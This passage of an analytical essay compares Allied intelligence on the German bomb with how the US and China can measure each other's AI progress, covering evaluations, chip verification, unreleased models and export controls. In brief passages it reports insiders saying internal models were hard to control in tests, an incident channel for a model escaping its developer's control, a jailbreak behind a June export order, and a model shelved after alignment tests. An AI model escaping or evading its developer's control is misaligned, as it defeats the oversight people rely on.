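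Watson, a historian and journalist, lists other evidence that reached the British that summer. Three German physicists visiting the heavy-water plant at Vemork told the Norwegian resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. A Norwegian at the plant reported that its heavy water went to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested laboratory work. R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, noticed that articles on fission in German journals described work from 1940 and 1941 but had not been submitted until February to April 1942. Jones inferred that the government had kept the work secret while it considered a bomb and had then lost interest.

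Jones's inference was much better than the American one, that open publication was a trick. It explained both the articles and the delay, and we now know that the army was giving up the project in those months. Rosbaud's report was valuable because it described a decision, which an outsider could not have photographed.

Watson concludes that Churchill's government knew for over a year that there would be no German bomb and let the Americans keep working without telling them. Arnold Kramish had argued much the same in a biography of Rosbaud. The Los Angeles Times review of that book, *The Griffin*, reports that by the summer of 1943 British intelligence described the German programme as "ceasing to be a source of grave anxiety".

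The documents behind the Rosbaud story are harder to examine. In *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, the physicist Harry Lustig calls Kramish's account "thinly documented". In 1986 the American government removed 15 letters between Rosbaud and Samuel Goudsmit from a library to review their classification. Rosbaud's family went to court to make MI6, the British secret service, release its file on him, but MI6 would not confirm that a file existed. In a later letter published by the American Physical Society, Lustig reports that the court rejected the complaint in a single line in April 2008. He still thinks there is good evidence that Rosbaud's news came in 1942, and both Jones and Goudsmit vouched for Rosbaud's role. Nobody outside MI6 can check how British officials interpreted the news.

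Charles Frank, Jones's deputy, is the best available witness. In AIP's *Charles Frank describes keeping track of nuclear work being done in Germany*, he recalls speaking to a contact at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, at least once a day and hearing virtually nothing that was clearly nuclear. His office reasoned that a big project that used radio would probably have had its own cipher, and it knew roughly the purpose of the German ciphers it could not read. But an extremely secret project might have avoided radio altogether, so Frank and his colleagues could say only that, "on all the evidence available", there appeared to be no German bomb project.

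This is a weaker claim than Watson's, and British behaviour fits it better. In November 1942, five months after Rosbaud's report, Britain sent troops in gliders to attack Vemork in Norway. The gliders crashed, most of the men died and the Germans executed the survivors. A government that had ruled out a German bomb is unlikely to have taken that risk, though Houghton says that General Groves had pressed for an attack, so it may have been partly a favour to an ally. By 1943 the British government seems to have thought a German bomb unlikely.

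The British kept even this to themselves until the end of 1943, according to Watson. They wanted to protect their sources, and they had quarrelled with the Americans over nuclear research. Some officials feared that good news would weaken the Allied effort, and many thought the Allies needed a bomb whatever Germany did. Watson argues that the news could have stopped the Manhattan Project before it began. But Roosevelt had approved the move from research to production on 17 June 1942, a week or two after the Berlin meeting. The news would more likely have mattered that December, when Bush wrote his report, though fear of Germany was not his only reason for wanting the money.

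Washington was not convinced even after it heard the British view. The two services did not trust each other much. The British expected to be the senior partners, while Groves intended to take their information and give back as little as he could. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), the Americans assumed that Germany had its best scientists and its full industrial capacity at work on a bomb unless there was positive knowledge to the contrary. The British had no such knowledge. Oppenheimer had also warned Furman that a German might find a way to separate isotopes "in his kitchen sink". If that was possible, the absence of huge plants proved little. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies did not know until shortly before the surrender that there was no threat, because each source gave them only a fragment, but this describes Washington better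 than London.

### The Strasbourg papers

The Alsos mission was set up to get positive knowledge by investigating on the ground. In late 1943, General George Marshall planned to send scientists into Italy behind the army. They would question Italian colleagues about all kinds of military research to hide a special interest in uranium. The Italians knew little, and two of them thought a German bomb would take at least ten years.

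Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, joined the mission as its scientific chief for the campaign in France. He spoke French and German and knew many of the people he was looking for. He knew nothing about the progress of the Manhattan Project, so the Germans could not have learned about it by capturing him. In Paris that August, Frédéric Joliot told the mission that the Germans who had worked in his laboratory had made little progress. Goudsmit thought Joliot didn't know what was happening in Germany.

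Strasbourg was more promising, because the Germans had built up a new university there and its teachers included the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's. The mission's commander, Boris Pash, entered the city on 25 November 1944 and found the physicists' homes empty. The next day he bluffed the director of the city hospital into showing him a physics laboratory, where he found the nuclear physicist Rudolf Fleischmann and five other scientists in medical clothing. They refused to talk. Weizsäcker had already gone, but he and his colleagues had left their papers behind.

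The papers were ordinary letters between colleagues, and most were not secret. One carried the letterhead of Heisenberg's institute with its new address and telephone number in Hechingen, a small town in the south-west. According to Big Think, R. V. Jones had already told Goudsmit about the move. Other letters showed that the Germans had not separated any useful amount of uranium-235. As late as August 1944 they were still in the early stages of reactor experiments and unsure how to design a reactor. Goudsmit judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates his conclusion to November, though Houghton says he reached the city only on 3 December.

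The letters were strong evidence because they had not been written for the Allies and came from people whom any serious project would have consulted. They also mentioned difficulties that a physicist would recognise and a forger would have had trouble inventing. Goudsmit reasoned that men who complained to each other about a small reactor experiment would probably have mentioned a large reactor if they had known of one. He could not rule out a separate project that these men had never heard of. A second reactor group did exist, under Kurt Diebner, though it was no nearer to a bomb.

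Bush accepted Goudsmit's reading at once. He told Eisenhower's chief of staff that the army could take another couple of years to win the war if necessary, since there would be no German bomb. Groves was more cautious, and in March 1945 he still wrote only that the papers tended to confirm that the Germans were "now behind us". An intelligence chief has good reason to be cautious, because he would be blamed for missing one hidden plant but not for ordering many unnecessary searches.

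In December 1944 the Americans also sent Moe Berg to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture was about a branch of theoretical physics far removed from bombs, and Berg could not follow much of it. At dinner afterwards Heisenberg remarked that Germany had all but lost the war. Berg walked back with him, talked about physics and did not use the pistol. The remark was weak evidence about a weapons programme, but it was consistent with the letters, and a man about to deliver a decisive weapon would have been less likely to make it.

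Groves worried most about the uranium ore that Germany had taken from Belgium, because the Strasbourg letters did not account for it. When his officers found most of it at Stassfurt in April 1945, he told Marshall that while the ore was missing, "we could not be sure" that Germany was not preparing to use atomic weapons. He now thought that possibility was gone. The mission also captured both reactor groups that spring. Weizsäcker revealed that the records were in a sealed drum in the cesspool behind his house. The mission collected some 400 secret reports, by Popp and colleagues' count, and found no trace of even the first stage of bomb development.

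The ore, the people and the records all supported the same conclusion, and each made up for gaps in the others. A secret group might not have appeared in the letters, but it could not have used ore that was still in a salt mine. The American programme continued without its German rival, and by this time the mission was also trying to keep German scientists and uranium away from the Soviet Union.

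### What the Germans knew

In July 1945 the Allies took ten of the captured scientists, including Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Hahn and Diebner, to Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones, and kept them there for six months. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August, Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed his government. Hahn said that if the Americans really had a uranium bomb, they had been very clever in keeping it secret.

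Historians have used the recordings to argue about whether these men had wanted to build a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains why the recordings can't settle the question. The eavesdroppers transcribed only what they thought important and reused the discs. Apart from a few passages, only an English translation survives. The scientists also contradicted each other. Weizsäcker hinted that they had not wanted to succeed, and another physicist called that absurd.

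The transcripts are better evidence of what the Germans knew about the Allies, because the men had little time to plan how to react. They may have suspected microphones, but when Diebner wondered aloud about them, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) finds scraps of foreign intelligence in the conversations. An informant in Switzerland had once told Heisenberg, correctly, that the Americans had built a heavy-water plant, but heavy water was a sideline of the American project. Weizsäcker remembered a letter from 1940 in which an acquaintance mentioned separating isotopes for General Electric. In 1944 a German official had asked Heisenberg about a rumour that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Diebner, who might have known more, said very little.

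In February 1945 the FBI was running a radio station that its German contacts believed was operated by their own agent. They asked him where the Americans were making heavy water, which laboratories used large amounts of uranium, how those laboratories protected people from neutrons, and whether the uranium rods had a protective covering. Wellerstein points out that these are questions from someone trying to build a reactor. The Germans did not ask about separating isotopes, although Oak Ridge had been running for more than a year, and they seem not to have known that the large American reactors at Hanford used graphite. The FBI therefore learned from the questions how little the Germans knew. Bethe and Weisskopf had seen the same danger in questioning Heisenberg.

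Groves tried to hide the project from the Germans by feeding them false information. His biographer Robert Norris, in a comment under Wellerstein's post, says that the Americans caught some German agents in 1944 and decided to send a false report in their name. Groves's security staff wanted to say that there was no atomic work in the United States. Groves preferred to admit to a little research at certain universities, by people who had nothing to do with the project, because a small effort was easier to believe than none. Wellerstein replies that a well-organised German service should have asked where Fermi was. A watch list like Oppenheimer's would have exposed the deception, because the false report left out the real specialists.

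The Germans were little inclined to check on Allied progress because they assumed they were ahead. According to Wellerstein, they expected the Allies to want to buy their reactor research after the war. At Farm Hall, Hahn recalled that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since early 1940. Flerov had noticed the same silence and correctly inferred, early enough for it to be useful, that the Allies were working on fission in secret.

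The Soviet Union learned much more because it had informants inside the American project. By early 1943 Boris Pash, then a counterintelligence officer, had discovered that members of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing secrets to a local Communist Party leader. Such informants could supply information that journals and photographs did not, including which methods had worked or failed.

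### People who know a rival's AI work

A watch list of leading AI researchers would be easy to draw up, because they sign papers, speak at conferences and announce their new jobs online. A rival could notice a chip design specialist joining a model developer, much as Allied intelligence looked for physicists who had started working with industry. One person's move means little, since people change jobs for money, family or a better manager, but a dozen specialists in one subject moving to the same company would be good evidence of what that company intends to do.

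A researcher who changes employer also brings knowledge of which ideas failed, even without copying a file, and this can save the new employer months of experiments. Such moves are common between American companies, and some researchers also move between the United States and China. The Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Employment contracts and trade-secret law restrict what people in his position may pass on, and some Chinese AI staff now face limits on foreign travel.

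Hiring from a rival therefore reveals the gap and also narrows it, but what a new employee knows quickly goes out of date. Bohr's account of German intentions was two years old when he gave it. The best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the American ones, so a researcher who left a rival a year ago can describe its habits and past mistakes but probably not its current best model.

Staff who talk to journalists can be more up to date, including about models that their employers have not released. A reporter who speaks to several employees separately has much better evidence than Compton had in 1942. But readers usually don't know who the sources are or what they have seen for themselves. An engineer may be reliable about whether a model exists but much less reliable about how it compares with a rival's, which the engineer has never tested in the same way. Employees may also want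 to embarrass their company or help it raise money. It is safest to treat such reports as a reason to look for something that can be measured.

Government evaluators can measure a model's abilities directly. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, access to new models before release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Evaluators with such access can question the developer and, as in the tests of hacking ability, run a model with some of its safeguards off.

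Early access lets a government learn of a dangerous ability in advance, and the published results give everybody else a measurement from an evaluator that isn't selling a model. It does little for a rival government, which has to wait for the results and then trust its competitor's officials. It also covers only the models a developer submits. Similarly, a visitor whom the Germans had invited to Leipzig could have measured the reactor experiment there very accurately without learning whether there was a plant somewhere else.

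### Checking an AI agreement

The Alsos mission could search drawers and dig up cesspools because Germany was losing the war. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would have to let the other inspect companies that were still competing. Each would want to see enough to catch cheating while revealing as little as possible about how its own models work. Most proposals for such checks start with the chips, because they can be counted and are hard to make, whereas anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them in minutes.

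| Proposal | What it would reveal | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chips and their locations | How much computing power each side has, and roughly where | Customers, suppliers and plans for expansion | Sellers already keep records; location checks exist for some chips |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and whether there are others | Equipment, network layout and other customers' business | The counting is simple; the access is a political problem |
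| Checks on training runs | How the chips were used and how large a run was | Training data, code and the model itself, without special protection | Researchers have tried parts of it on small models |

Chip records would work like an inventory of uranium. Manufacturers would report every advanced chip they made, and owners would report sales, breakages and transfers. A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a signal that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer takes 10 milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most

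200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. Delays in the network can make a chip look farther off than it is, but they can't make it look nearer. In 2025 Nvidia built optional software that estimates location from such delays. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Shanghai. It would not show who was renting the chip, which is the main uncertainty about the foreign computing power that Chinese developers use.

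An inventory also depends on an accurate starting figure. Groves knew how much ore Germany had taken, so he could tell that some was missing. Nobody has such a figure for the chips already smuggled into China or for Huawei's total output. An agreement would have to begin with declarations that the other side could check only roughly, against factory output and satellite estimates of large sites.

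Inspectors on the ground could count the machines in a building like those at Horinger and read their serial numbers, while an analyst with satellite pictures has to infer the number of chips from the cooling units. Nuclear inspectors have long combined such visits with records, seals and cameras. They can also measure the composition of enriched uranium, but inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. For that, they would need some record of the chip's work.

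In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get such a record. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the model changes but does not reveal the model. The developer would keep a full account of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would later pick some chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show which run each belonged to. The inspector could then repeat a small part of that run to check whether the result matched.

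Random checks can be surprisingly efficient. If a hidden run has used a fraction *f* of the chips and an inspector examines *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one of the chips involved is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a tenth of the chips were involved, an inspector who checked 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one chip in a hundred were involved, the chance would fall to 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 to reach 95%. The calculation assumes that the fingerprints have not been falsified and that every chip is on the list. Chips in an undeclared building could not be picked, so checks on training would depend on a complete inventory.

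The hardest part is repeating the run, because that requires the data, methods and parameters that a rival would most like to steal. The two sides could repeat it on sealed machines that both had examined and that reported only whether the results matched, but each would worry that the other had tampered with them. The same calculation on thousands of chips can also give slightly different results each time, so inspectors would have to tell harmless differences from cheating. These problems may be solvable, but such a system is still far from one on which a government would stake its security.

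Even a perfect count would become less useful as training methods improved. An agreement that capped the number of operations in a run would have to lower the cap as developers learned to do more with fewer, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that they have been learning quickly. A cheat would also need fewer chips each year, so the small values of *f* are the ones to worry about. Inspection is therefore more likely to rule out a huge secret project than to guarantee that no rival has trained a dangerous model. The Allies had a similar but easier task, because any plant small enough to escape them could not have made a bomb in time.

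The American–Chinese dialogue on AI and the incident channel of September 2026 belong at the modest end of this range. An incident channel carries what one government chooses to tell the other, such as that a model has escaped its developer's control or that an attack on a network was not deliberate. It exposes few secrets and needs no new technology. It could also let one side ask about an alarming rumour before acting on it, which Compton had no way of doing in June 1942, though asking would itself reveal something. The answer would be more useful if the receiving side could check it against its own observations, such as traffic on its own networks. A few accurate reports would give each government some reason to believe the next one, and a false report would hurt the sender by weakening that trust.

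## Unreleased models and tightening secrecy

The estimates that put Chinese developers four to eight months behind all compare released models, so they leave out models that developers have trained but not released. In 2026 the leading American companies withheld some very strong models. The American and Chinese governments also began to control who could use the best models or take the technology abroad.

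### Evidence of stronger internal models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell and have struggled to control these models in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models altogether.

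Two dozen sources are much better than one, but colleagues can pick up the same rumour from each other. "Far more powerful" is also not a measurement. Employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to stress how strong its models are, as does a company that wants to sell shares.

Outsiders can check mathematical evidence of what unreleased models can do. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error.

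A rival can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, so these papers are solid evidence of the model's ability. It is harder to tell how typical the results are, because the papers show only the successes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, which means that it made progress on roughly 9% of them. A rival also couldn't have worked out from the papers how good the model was at hacking or AI research, which it would most like to know.

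Both companies have since deliberately disclosed a little about their internal models. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, including that of an unreleased November model. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wait at each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's curve and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. The curve ends with three internal models dated August, September and November, according to 凤凰网. The November model has a much lower loss than the others and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on a combined measure of ability.

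A Chinese developer could therefore learn within about five weeks that Anthropic had a stronger model, but not much about what the model did well. It also had to trust that a competitor had plotted the points honestly.

### How long developers hold models back

To estimate this hidden lead in months, an outsider needs to know how long developers wait before they release a model, but only scattered dates are available.

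GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023 (*GPT-4 System Card*, 2023). CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* (University of Maryland) recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page report on its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 without intending to release the model to the public. Anthropic gave access to selected partners instead, so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had anything similar. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

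| Model | Earliest known date | What happened next | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | Release in March 2023 | 7 months |
| Mythos Preview | Announcement on 7 April 2026 | Partners only; release of Fable 5 on 9 June | 9 weeks to a public successor |
| Anthropic's August model | August 2026 | Unreleased on 4 December | 3 to 4 months so far |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | News report of 28 September 2026 | Shelved; release of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November | About 7 weeks to a public successor |
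| OpenAI's mathematics model | Papers of 6 October 2026 | On Mills's list of unreleased models on 24 November | At least 7 weeks |
| Anthropic's November model | November 2026 | Unreleased on 4 December | Up to 5 weeks so far |

Several of these delays are minimums. OpenAI must have had the mathematics model for some time before it could post 722 papers, and nobody outside the company knows how long. The August model may matter less than its age suggests, because 凤凰网 describes only the November model as a clear advance on Fable 5.2. Anthropic may therefore already be selling something as good as the August model. The delay that matters to a rival is how long the leader has had an ability that nobody can buy. For the best American models of 2026, a reasonable guess is two to four months.

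The dates do not show that delays are getting longer, since GPT-4 waited seven months. But a delay of the same length probably hides more than it used to. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a four-month delay would hide

14 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.7 points.

AP (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as it was a year ago. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the independent evaluation group had extensive access to the company. If Anthropic's models also gained points on Epoch AI's index twice as fast, four months would hide more than nine points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That assumption is very uncertain, because faster research need not produce proportionally faster gains.

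An outsider may also confuse a hidden model with a pause, because in both cases no new model goes on sale. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. A delay like this slows the developer down because the model does not exist yet, whereas a developer that holds back a finished model can still use it to write code and run experiments.

### Correcting the release gap

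The release gap is accurate only if both sides wait equally long. Suppose the leader first has an ability on date *L* and releases it *a* months later. The follower first has it on date *F* and releases it *b* months later. Then

release gap = (*F* + *b*) − (*L* + *a*),

and the gap in possession, the time between the dates on which the two sides actually had the ability, is

*F* − *L* = release gap + *a* − *b*.

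| Release gap | Leader's wait (*a*) | Follower's wait (*b*) | Gap in possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 8 months | −1 month |

In the last row, the apparent follower was actually a month ahead but delayed its model's release. This is possible only if its wait was longer than the release gap plus the leader's wait.

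Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* warns that it probably understates the true gap if closed laboratories are holding back stronger models. If American developers wait two to four months before releasing a model and Chinese developers wait at most one, then a gap of four to eight months between releases means that Chinese developers have comparable models five months (4 + 2 − 1) to twelve months (8 + 4 − 0) after American developers do.

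When applying this range, *a* must be the time between the completion and release of the older model that the follower has matched. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking, but Anthropic has not said how long it had Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February. If the wait was only a few weeks, the gaps that evaluators measured in the summer need little correction. The larger correction will apply when Chinese developers match the models that American companies are holding back now.

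The formula also fails if the leader never releases an ability, because *a* then never ends. Mills reports that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, Chinese developers would soon match everything on sale. The release gap would shrink towards zero, though the real gap might be growing. A government that relied on published comparisons would conclude that its rival had caught up.

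### Unreleased Chinese models

There is much less evidence about what Chinese developers are holding back. Neither DeepSeek nor its Chinese competitors seem to have published anything like the American loss curves with internal models marked on them, and no Chinese counterpart to Mills's article is known. An engineer in China takes a greater risk by talking to a foreign reporter than one in California does, so the lack of leaks is weak evidence that Chinese developers are holding nothing back.

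Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that China "apparently shares its best with everyone". Chinese developers have good reasons to release quickly. A strong open-weight model attracts investors and skilled staff, and a company short of chips can let others run the model on their own hardware while it trains the next one. The qualifier "apparently" is important because Webster is describing what companies have published, and some of them also keep models closed.

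The accusation that Moonshot copied Claude Fable offers a clue to how long Chinese companies wait to announce a finished model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable's answers, it must have finished K3 less than 37 days before announcing it. Fable was also unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, which left Moonshot under three weeks to collect answers. A company could just about fit that into the last stage of training, but the tight schedule makes it less likely that Fable contributed most of K3's ability. If the accusation is false, the dates set no limit on Moonshot's wait.

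The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials and companies discussed models "yet to be released". Every developer has a next model in preparation, so this does not by itself suggest a hidden Chinese lead.

If Chinese releases trail American ones by six months, and American companies wait two months before releasing a model, a Chinese company with a secret lead would have to hide its best model for more than eight months. During that time, competitors would be winning customers with better products than the ones it was selling. A government laboratory would not need customers, but it would need many chips and researchers that Chinese companies also want. A hidden Chinese lead is therefore unlikely, though this conclusion is based more on incentives than on anything outsiders have observed.

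### American restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On 12 June the American government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

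The order did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It said a demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but the government published no evidence against its account.

Two weeks later the government allowed some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back, and that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models. But on 8 July, according to The Straits Times, Mythos was still available only to trusted American organisations.

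OpenAI meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it to a small group of approved partners. Also in June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

The order of 12 June hid very little. Chinese laboratories lost less than three weeks in which they might have tested Fable, and they could still read Anthropic's published results. If the order had lasted, the ban on use by foreign employees might have mattered more, because some of the people building Anthropic's models could no longer have used them and would have had less to tell a future employer.

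The voluntary scheme attracted less attention, but it directly affects the release gap because it can add a month to *a*. A release to approved partners can add more. Because Mythos is restricted, foreign evaluators can test only the filtered Fable and must rely on Anthropic and friendly governments for figures on the unfiltered model.

### Chinese restrictions

China had been tightening its own controls since the spring. The Straits Times reports that in April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. China has since extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies. The curbs keep knowledge in the country without affecting customers. They also make it harder for foreigners to learn through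 informal conversations at conferences which methods Chinese laboratories have given up on.

In the month or so before 8 July, the Ministry of Commerce held talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, both open and closed. One person familiar with the talks said that officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had gone further, proposing to bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. An official court journal published a summary of their discussion.

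The proposal that China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry issued on 16 October was much milder (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 bans and 26 restrictions. The banned exports include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defence or core government work. A company would need a licence to export a restricted technology.

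Foreigners could use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which lets a customer's program send questions to the model, without the ministry counting this as an export. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that installing such a model on a foreign customer's own machines would count. Publishing a restricted AI technology as open source would also need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the company applied. The rules would not cover technology that companies or researchers have already made public as open source or in academic papers.

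Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, describes a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. It gives three ways in which a large model can come under the rules:

- Its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has more than two trillion parameters.
- It is among the ten most capable in the world.

With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 would have qualified on size alone. The ranking test is vaguer, because somebody has to decide which benchmarks count, and evaluators already disagree about how close Chinese models are to the frontier. The account also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained rights to open-source and license their technology abroad. Both did so within six days of the proposal.

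The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have published a final list by early December. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or before a foreign owner takes it over. They must name the recipient and describe the technology, its purpose and its expected price.

As written, the proposal would hide little from foreign evaluators. They could still test Chinese models online, and on their own servers as long as licences were granted automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while the government gained more oversight of technology transfers. But the proposal would also let the government stop a release. An October column, The Straits Times' *No, China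 isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the release of open models, even though it isn't doing so now.

Webster thinks that a growing cyber threat to China's own interests might change the government's mind. The proposal is already a step in that direction. According to Xinhua, it would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Foreign institutes have measured the hacking ability of Chinese models more thoroughly than most other abilities, but it would be among the first they could no longer measure as well if Beijing withheld the models best at hacking. The government evidently did not yet see a need to do so in 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits.

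### Which measures hide progress

A restriction on use does not necessarily make a rival's progress harder to see. The table separates the two effects.

| Measure | Who loses the use of a model | What a rival can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model internal | Everyone outside the company | Nearly everything, unless the company publishes results |
| Release to approved partners | Everyone else | Results of its own tests; published scores remain |
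| American order of June 2026 | Everyone, for under three weeks | Very little |
| Government access before release | Nobody, apart from a delay | Up to a month of progress |
| Chinese travel curbs and penalties for leaks | Nobody | What staff know about methods and plans |
| Chinese licences for open-weight releases | Nobody while licences are automatic | The parameters, if officials refuse a licence |

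Companies hide the most progress by choosing to hold models back. Neither government ordered Anthropic to keep its November model internal. The Chinese measures on staff hide the next most, because they restrict knowledge of methods, which benchmarks cannot reveal. Among the government measures, the licences for open-weight models could reduce visibility the most in future. If Chinese companies offered their best models only online, CAISI could no longer run them privately or be sure that the developer had not changed them between tests.

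### Disclosure duties for internal models

Some laws require more disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

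The summaries are confidential, and SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others, so a developer need not tell the public that an internal model exists. The law's threshold may be a bigger weakness. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, and the law's model-specific duties do not seem to apply to such models. An efficient developer could have a very strong internal model without having to tell California about it.

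The European Union's threshold is lower, but its rules mostly concern models on the European market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes that the rules for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025 and were due to become enforceable a year later. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will. In principle, the Commission could learn of a model before customers do. It is doubtful whether this duty covers a model that the developer never intends to offer in Europe, because the law exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. GovAI found no strong evidence that the law had led companies to delay or withhold models in Europe, although its data covered only the first ten months.

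None of these rules gives foreign competitors information directly. California may learn about an American internal model and the Ministry of Commerce about a Chinese one, but neither has to tell the other side. The same is true of the American scheme that gives the government access to models before release.

Voluntary reporting can reach a wider audience. Anthropic has proposed regularly measuring how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. It also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's assessment gives an idea of what outsiders would learn. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it relied on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR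 also reported that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together, so even a rival who had read all of it might not have known how fast Anthropic was moving.

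## How evidence about a rival is read, and whether more of it slows a race

If the Allies had known in 1942 how little Germany was doing, they might have built the bomb later or not at all. But clear evidence about a rival can prevent a mistaken race only if officials interpret it correctly and then act differently because of it. Between 1942 and 1965 the American government failed at each of these at least once.

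### Projecting a rival from oneself

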